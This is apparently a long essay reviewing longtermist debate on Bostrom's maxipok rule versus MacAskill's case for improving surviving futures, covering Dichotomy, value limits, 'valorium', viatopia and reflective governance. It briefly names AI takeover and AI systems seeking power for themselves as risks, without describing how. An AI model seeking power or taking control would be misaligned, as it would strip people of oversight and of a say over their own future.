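They also argue that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of an ordinary problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. They think few problems are this hard, except those that are impossible in theory or that nobody has any plan for attacking. Critics of work on Flourishing may well think that it has no such plan.

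It is easier to defend the claim that work on a better future is neglected. Most people don't want to die, so they have a reason to support work against extinction once they see the danger. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. Few people care nearly as much about how distant galaxies are used.

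In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, two people questioned the trillion-dollar figure. Christopher Clay pointed out that governments spend much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett, who organized the discussion, added that officials use the figure for much smaller trade-offs. Even without the figure, concern about extinction is plainly more widespread. Another participant, OscarD, observed that this wider concern makes reducing extinction risk more tractable as well as less neglected. MacAskill agreed, but thought that neglectedness mattered more.

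Forethought's rough numbers support a stronger conclusion than the one it draws. It estimates that the problem of Flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable. The last two factors roughly cancel, so work on Flourishing would be about 100 times more valuable, or 10 times more valuable under the least favorable combination. Forethought concludes only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark", which suggests that MacAskill and Trammell don't put much weight on this multiplication. That seems sensible given how uncertain the tractability estimate is.

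### Which worlds get saved

Trammell also argues that Surviving is less valuable than it looks. If our work prevents a catastrophe, we probably live in a world where catastrophe was likely, and such a world may be badly run in other ways too. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds, a well-run one with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing of 19%, and a badly run one with a 38% risk and Flourishing of 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and Flourishing is 10%.

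Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we hadn't prevented it. The probability that we are in the badly run world is then 38/(38 + 2), or 95%, so expected Flourishing is only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Saving the world is therefore worth about a fifth of what we estimated from the average.

The correlation could also run the other way. Perhaps a given amount of computation can support much more capable minds than we think. That would make an AI takeover more likely, but it would also let a civilization create more value with the same resources, so the future would be more valuable in the worlds where the risk is higher. MacAskill and Trammell think the pessimistic correlation is stronger, but admit that this is debatable. Their factor of five comes entirely from the invented numbers.

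### How the EA Forum divided

In March 2025, before the series appeared, the EA Forum held a week of debate on whether an extra person or dollar does more good by reducing the chance of our extinction than by improving futures where we survive. In the *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), many of those who favored reducing extinction risk gave tractability as the reason. One commenter, Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Bella also thought it was not very tractable, and Mjreard thought extinction might be the only thing we can affect whose consequences reliably last.

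Tremlett was also uneasy about shaping the future in substantive ways, because visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. Most moral views do at least support preventing extinction. Kenneth Diao replied that this worry is self-defeating, because if we expect the future to go badly by our own standards, it's less clear why we should make sure it happens. But someone can distrust their own vision of the future and still expect later generations to do better.

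On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that ordinary people already have reason to worry about extinction, while few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. OllieBase objected that nearly every political movement wants to steer society in a better direction. Shiller answered that those movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years. This reply is persuasive when applied to who will own star systems, but less so when applied to preventing autocracy, which many people already work on. Forethought agrees that autocracy gets a lot of attention, but notes that very few people work on military coups that use AI.

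The debate also defined "our" extinction as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world where AI killed every human and continued to exist could count as survival. In Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill suggested a 1–5% chance of an event this century that would eventually lead to it. William Kiely chose to ignore the definition when voting. People who agreed about what to work on could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

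### Is a mediocre future an OK outcome?

Several participants in Tremlett's thread rejected the choice between a better future and a safer one. Maxime Riché argued that improving the futures where we survive is already a way to reduce existential risk. Jelle Donders noted that existential risk is much broader than extinction, and Owen Cotton-Barratt thought most work on existential risk from AI improves the futures where we survive.

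Bostrom's definitions give them some support, since he counts flawed realizations as existential catastrophes. Suppose that S is 80%, that one surviving future in ten is as good as the best feasible one, and that the other nine permanently achieve 1% of their potential. F is then about 11%. If Bostrom classifies those nine as flawed realizations, the probability of an OK outcome is only 8%. Doubling the share of excellent futures would raise that probability to 16% without changing S. In this case, maxipok favors working on what MacAskill calls Flourishing.

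Because Bostrom set no threshold, it is less clear what maxipok recommends if every surviving future permanently achieves about 10% of its potential. Such a future might have no war or poverty and be far better than anything in history, so few people would call it "dismally" flawed. If it counts as OK, maxipok gives us no reason to improve it further. If it doesn't, humanity is almost certainly heading for an existential catastrophe, and the total risk is far higher than the usual estimates of 15–20% for this century.

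Forethought avoids this problem by counting a future as a catastrophe only if it is worth almost nothing. It defends this definition by saying that people use the term this way. That may fairly describe where most of the effort goes, but S is then much larger than the probability that Bostrom told people to maximize. The figure of 36 is therefore a better argument against working only on extinction and AI takeover than against maxipok as Bostrom wrote it.

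### What to aim for

The practical proposals in MacAskill's series either keep options open or steer the world in a better direction. People could keep options open by stopping anyone from using AGI to become an autocrat, and by slowing the period when AI rapidly improves itself. They could steer the world by deciding what values to give advanced AI, what rights digital beings should have, and how to make collective decisions. Some of this work can start on a small scale. For instance, rules for mining asteroids might set precedents for owning other star systems.

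Forethought also suggests giving AI values that would lead to a good future even if humans lose control of it. This could raise the value of an outcome that many people simply count as a catastrophe.

Dai thinks anyone who believes F is so low should want to pause AI development now, whereas MacAskill would rather pause after AI reaches human level. A pause now would give people time to improve AI's grasp of philosophy and to persuade companies to think about AI's values. Another participant replied that a pause could be ten times more useful once AI can help with these problems. Dai worries that AI will speed up mathematics and technology much more than philosophy, and might set philosophy back by producing persuasive bad arguments.

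None of these proposals requires a picture of the ideal society, and MacAskill thinks committing to one would be a serious mistake. He instead proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He developed the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), where he compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can still see the point of a good education.

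The essay contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but past ideals have often looked appalling to later generations. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever goals people later choose, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and organize public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

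A reader named Rafael raised a related problem in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. If we will probably miss the best futures anyway, it might be wiser to make reliable improvements to the society we have, and the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best outcome. Moorhouse replied that making great futures more likely is, like maxipok, only a heuristic for maximizing expected value. He hopes the two approaches will usually recommend similar things, since concentrating power, for example, looks bad under both.

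Viatopia resembles the trustworthy civilization that Bostrom recommended in his reply to Beckstead. But such a civilization may be hard to recognize. Dai objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that most people lack the ability or the philosophical training to reflect well on their values, and that moral views are partly a competition for status. A society could debate carefully for a long time, keep its risk of catastrophe very low, and still settle on the wrong values.

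## Does the rule fail if futures differ by degree?

Reducing the risk of extinction can make the future worse. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5% less valuable at every future time.

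Suppose a world government would raise humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 100% but permanently reduce the value of the future by 5%. If survival without the government is worth 1, the existential impact of forming it is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net effect is −0.04, which lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Under maxipok, the government should still be formed, because an OK outcome becomes more likely and a 5% loss is far from a catastrophe. The rule gives the wrong answer here whenever the permanent loss exceeds 1%.

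This result depends on the danger being temporary. Suppose terrorists would pose a 1% risk in every century, and only a world government could stop them. Without a world government, humanity's chance of lasting six centuries would be 0.99^6, or about 94%, so forming one and accepting the 5% loss would already be better. The example works if the danger would soon pass, or if people would find a way to end it with a smaller loss.

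### What would make the rule right?

MacAskill and Assadi restate maxipok precisely enough that a case like this could refute it. They say that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action near-best in overall impact must also be close to near-best in existential impact. "Near-best" might mean 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. If the only options are to form the world government or do nothing, doing nothing is best overall but has none of the available existential impact, so the precise rule fails.

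They use the name Dichotomy for an assumption that, in their experience, people who accept maxipok often rely on. Under this assumption, possible futures fall into two clusters according to how much difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. One cluster has low or near-zero value and the other has high value. There is very little probability between them, and nothing we do can move the future outside them. This is a sharper version of Bostrom's remark about very good and very bad futures. If Dichotomy is true, the world government would either preserve nearly all of the future's value or destroy nearly all of it.

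Dichotomy supports maxipok if we also assume that we can meaningfully change the probability of the low cluster, and that moving a future within its cluster matters very little compared with moving it to the other one. Nearly all the benefit of a very good action then comes from making catastrophe less likely.

The clusters have to be very narrow for this to work. If the high cluster runs from 99 to 100, an action that reliably raises the future's value from 99 to 99.5 does about as much good as cutting existential risk by half a percentage point, which few projects could do.

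The possibility of a permanent dictatorship also makes Dichotomy look doubtful, since the result could be anything from horrible to wonderful, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi still consider three arguments for it. One is that surviving societies will converge on something near the best. The other two don't depend on people coming to agree about what is good.

### An upper limit on value

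Perhaps there is a limit to how good a future can be, and getting close to it isn't very hard. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended, and animals suffer very little. The paper rejects swapping a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That suggests the utopia already has a significant fraction of the greatest possible value.

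A moral theory can capture this by adding up everyone's well-being and then applying a function that levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent. If the utopia's total well-being is 1 unit, its value is tanh(1), or 76% of the maximum. Twice as much well-being gives 96%, and three times as much gives 99.5%. Many different civilizations would then have close to the maximum value. Capping value in this way also avoids what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous good outweighs any ordinary loss.

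However, the limit has to be within a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, many surviving civilizations will fall well short of it. If it is too low, the world may already be close to it, and there is no longer an astronomical amount to gain by avoiding catastrophe.

The theory also makes today's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as how happy ancient societies were or how many aliens there are. If the universe already contains a vast amount of well-being, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the curve relating well-being to value is almost straight. A human future with twice as much well-being would then add almost exactly twice as much value, so good futures would no longer cluster in value.

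### Futures worse than nothing

An empty universe and a universe full of suffering are both "not OK" under maxipok. Suppose an OK future is worth 100, an empty one 0, and one full of suffering −100. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the empty future to the OK one adds 1 to the expected value. Shifting 0.9 points from the future full of suffering to the OK one adds 1.8. Under maxipok, the first shift is better, although the second adds nearly twice as much expected value.

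The mistake could be far larger if there is no limit to how bad things can get. MacAskill and Assadi ask us to imagine that the whole solar system will support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Someone could create a technology that might end civilization painlessly before this begins, but would otherwise make the suffering population ten times larger. If ten times as many victims are ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of a painless end exceeds 90%. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10%, which reverses its own set-up.) If badness had a limit and the larger population were only 5% worse, a chance of about 5% would be enough. Taking the gamble at those odds seems reckless, and we can apparently always make a bad future worse by making it bigger.

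If there is a limit to how good a future can be but none to how bad, bad futures are spread over an enormous range instead of clustering. It might then be best to make some of them less bad.

An upper limit on how good the future can be also makes humanity's survival look bad in expectation. Humanity could in principle reach about 10^22 star systems. If a utopia around one star is nearly as good as possible, a universe devoted to suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one-in-10^22 chance of that universe would outweigh the value of every good future, so the limit does not help defend maxipok. Most people would probably sooner give up the limit, but this argument for Dichotomy depends on it.

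A commenter on the online summary doubted that the future will contain vast numbers of miserable lives. They argued that a life is bad if the person living it would prefer to die, so bad lives should be rare as long as people can end them. They made an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists. But the argument works only if the victims understand their situation and have some control over it. Animals in factory farms lack both, and digital minds might too if their owners could restart them at will.

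### Are the best uses of resources vastly better than the rest?

The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that a few uses of matter and energy may be enormously better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that made anything else would produce orders of magnitude less value, so its future would be nearly worthless by comparison.

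They call this claim "extremity of the best." As they define it, likely uses of resources, excluding harmful ones and the very best, must be worth on average less than a thousandth of a near-best use.

The claim depends on how future people are likely to use their resources. The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't establish the claim, since almost no arrangement is a working car either, and companies still make cars. The claim also requires a particular ratio between the value of the best uses and that of typical ones, so it isn't enough that a few uses are much better. Physical limits on how much computation a given amount of energy can support probably also limit how much value it can produce.

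Human experience provides some evidence on each side. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

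On the other hand, our sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. That would make extreme peaks less likely. But both patterns could hold at once. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a thought experiment with two options. The first is ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of our lives. The second is three days of the best experience possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so the second option is better only if the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as the best we have had. They think the first option is better, or at least not clearly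 worse.

We may just be unable to imagine joys as great as our worst pains, though. Our ancestors faced stronger selection pressure for intense pain than for intense joy, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in minutes but can't gain anything comparable so quickly. Other kinds of minds might feel such joys.

Other theories of value make the question even harder. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it isn't clear how anyone could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi seem right to remain agnostic about the whole claim.

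### Futures divided among many groups

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space and use them differently. Suppose people who make valorium control 30% of all resources, and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per unit of resources. The future then has about 30% of the greatest possible value, which puts it in neither cluster. If better moral views spread a little further before space is settled, and this raised the valorium makers' share to 31%, the future would be about 3% better. That would be a huge gain, but it wouldn't count as preventing an existential catastrophe, because the change isn't drastic.

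Convergence avoids the problem only if nearly every group converges. An upper limit on value might avoid it, since 30% of the universe could be enough to get close to the limit, but only if the other groups don't produce anything bad. A single owner could also divide resources between selfish and moral aims in any proportion.

The commenter who doubted that miserable lives would be common also argued that division could restore Dichotomy if there are enough groups. Suppose 10,000 equal groups each have an independent 30% chance of using their resources well. The share of resources used well will almost certainly be between 28% and 32%. All surviving futures will then be about equally good, so avoiding extinction until the division happens matters most.

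But a predictable average can still be influenced. If better moral education raised every group's chance from 30% to 31%, the expected share would rise by one percentage point. The groups also may not be independent, since they would all come from the same civilization and might inherit the same mistakes. The objection therefore depends on the commenter's further claim that the average would be hard to influence.

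### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

Nobody knows whether value has a limit, how good valorium would be, or whether surviving societies will converge. Suppose we give Dichotomy a 50% chance. If it is true, the future is worth either 0 or 100, and if it is false, every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. There is then a 40% chance that the future's value is between 10 and 90, so our expectations are not dichotomous.

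MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that this argument is incomplete. If the best futures are much better on theories that support Dichotomy than on others, most of the expected value comes from cases where Dichotomy is true. We might then have to act as if it were true, even if we thought it unlikely.

To check this, we need a way to compare amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers don't agree on one. We could assume that every theory assigns the same value to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, or to something ordinary, such as stubbing a toe. MacAskill and Assadi consider five methods. None of them implies that the best futures are better if value has a reasonable upper limit than if it doesn't. But two imply that the best futures are better if extremity of the best is true, so extremity of the best could hold in expectation even if it is probably false.

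They object that this reasoning has no stopping point. If we take seriously the view that the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than typical uses, we should also consider views that it is 100,000 times or ten billion times better. If each step makes the ratio 100 times larger but our confidence only ten times smaller, each step adds ten times as much expected value as the one before, and the total has no limit. This is a good reason to distrust these methods of comparison, but it doesn't show which method to use instead. The argument from division is stronger because it doesn't depend on which method we choose.

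### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. These might include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place when society adjusts to AGI. Lowering existential risk from 20% to 19.9% would also meet the threshold. *Against Maxipok* stresses that the argument doesn't make reducing existential risk any less valuable in absolute terms.

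In a 2026 comment, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He gave a more than 50% chance to an event that meaningfully affects civilization's long-term value, but a lower chance to one whose effects we could predict. These figures suggest that preventing extinction is a small part of the problem. They are weaker evidence against maxipok, because an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if life still spread to the stars.

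### Maxipok as a heuristic

Cotton-Barratt objects in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that a heuristic cannot be false. Maxipok will sometimes give bad advice, he argues, and we should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other reasonable heuristics. He contrasts it with "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. That claim can be false, and he has argued against it himself, though he accepts that Bostrom sometimes writes as if he supported it.

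*Beyond Existential Risk* states maxipok precisely, as the claim that every near-best action must be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt thinks this rule is much stronger than Bostrom's, and he isn't sure he would have agreed with it even when he broadly accepted maxipok. A single counterexample refutes the precise rule, but he would have wanted practical guidelines for finding better actions before abandoning maxipok as a heuristic. MacAskill and Assadi suggest some guidelines, but he thinks they don't show that following these would do more good in expectation than following maxipok.

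This criticism fairly limits what the world-government case can prove, since nobody has shown that choices like it are common. But the precise rule covers only the highest-stakes decisions. A heuristic that works for 95 decisions out of 100 may still be a poor guide if the other five include writing the constitution of a world government.

We also can't always easily tell what a heuristic recommends. A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk, when we can't tell whether to slow AI down or to press on and hope to make it safe before less careful people build it. People who want to improve lock-ins face the same uncertainty, and they also have to judge which values and institutions would be better.

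Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. We may be able to lock in many things that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes, but he suggests that most of them would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Those would themselves be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. He allows for exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

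The arithmetic gives this defense some support. A lock-in that removes 5% of the future's value would have to be 19 times as likely as one that removes 95% to do as much expected damage. Large losses may also be common, since MacAskill himself argues that one serious moral mistake could eliminate most of the future's value.

Some grand challenges may also be existential risks. In a tiny survey that MacAskill ran at a summit on existential security, the 16 respondents ranked the concentration of human power through AI as the top priority, just ahead of AI systems that seek power for themselves. Maxipok already covers both problems, since either could lead to a permanent dictatorship. The weaker Dichotomy helps much less if groups with different values will divide up space, because even small changes in their shares would then matter.

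### Good reflective governance

Cotton-Barratt's alternative adds a second aim to maxipok. He thinks a great future requires people to get many decisions right, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If people face 20 such decisions, an 80% chance of getting each one right gives them only about a 1% chance of getting them all right, while a 99% chance on each gives them an 82% chance. Great futures therefore probably come from some process that makes good decisions systematically, and such a process would get nearly everything right. Cotton-Barratt expects most other futures in which humanity survives to be far less valuable, and he gives a small probability to hellish futures and to ones in which different groups divide up space.

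He calls the aim good reflective governance, where the people or institutions that control the future start with good enough values, and reflect well enough, to achieve something great. Like extinction, this state should tend to last, because good decision-makers would want their successors to decide at least as well. We can therefore hope to influence the long-term future by making good reflective governance more likely, even though most effects of our actions become impossible to predict within about a thousand years.

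But Cotton-Barratt doesn't think we should try to set up such a system in the next 20 years or so, because we don't yet know what it needs. A thoughtful dictatorship could reflect for a very long time and still miss what is valuable. He worries more about leaving out something essential than about including too much, since good reflection can discard what isn't important. For now, he favors encouraging honesty, cooperation and truth-seeking, and studying what good reflection would involve. This is close to MacAskill's viatopia, but Cotton-Barratt is more sceptical about other attempts to lock things in, because they may prevent later generations from thinking properly about what to do.

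Another commenter argued that nearly all of our positive impact will come from influencing whether humanity has a comprehensive process of reflection at all and what share of resources people use according to its conclusions. If that is right, a perfect process that guides only 40% of resources might secure little more than 40% of the possible value.

### Would rivals agree on it?

Maxipok may also be easier for people with different values to accept. One commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world. They would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide.

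This is an important practical advantage, but it applies mainly to preventing extinction. Maxipok also calls for preventing permanently flawed societies, and rival governments may see each other's ideal society as permanently flawed. Some of the measures in *Beyond Existential Risk* might be easier to agree on. For example, governments that disagree about who should own the stars could still accept a temporary ban on claiming them, as long as none expects to win a race for them.
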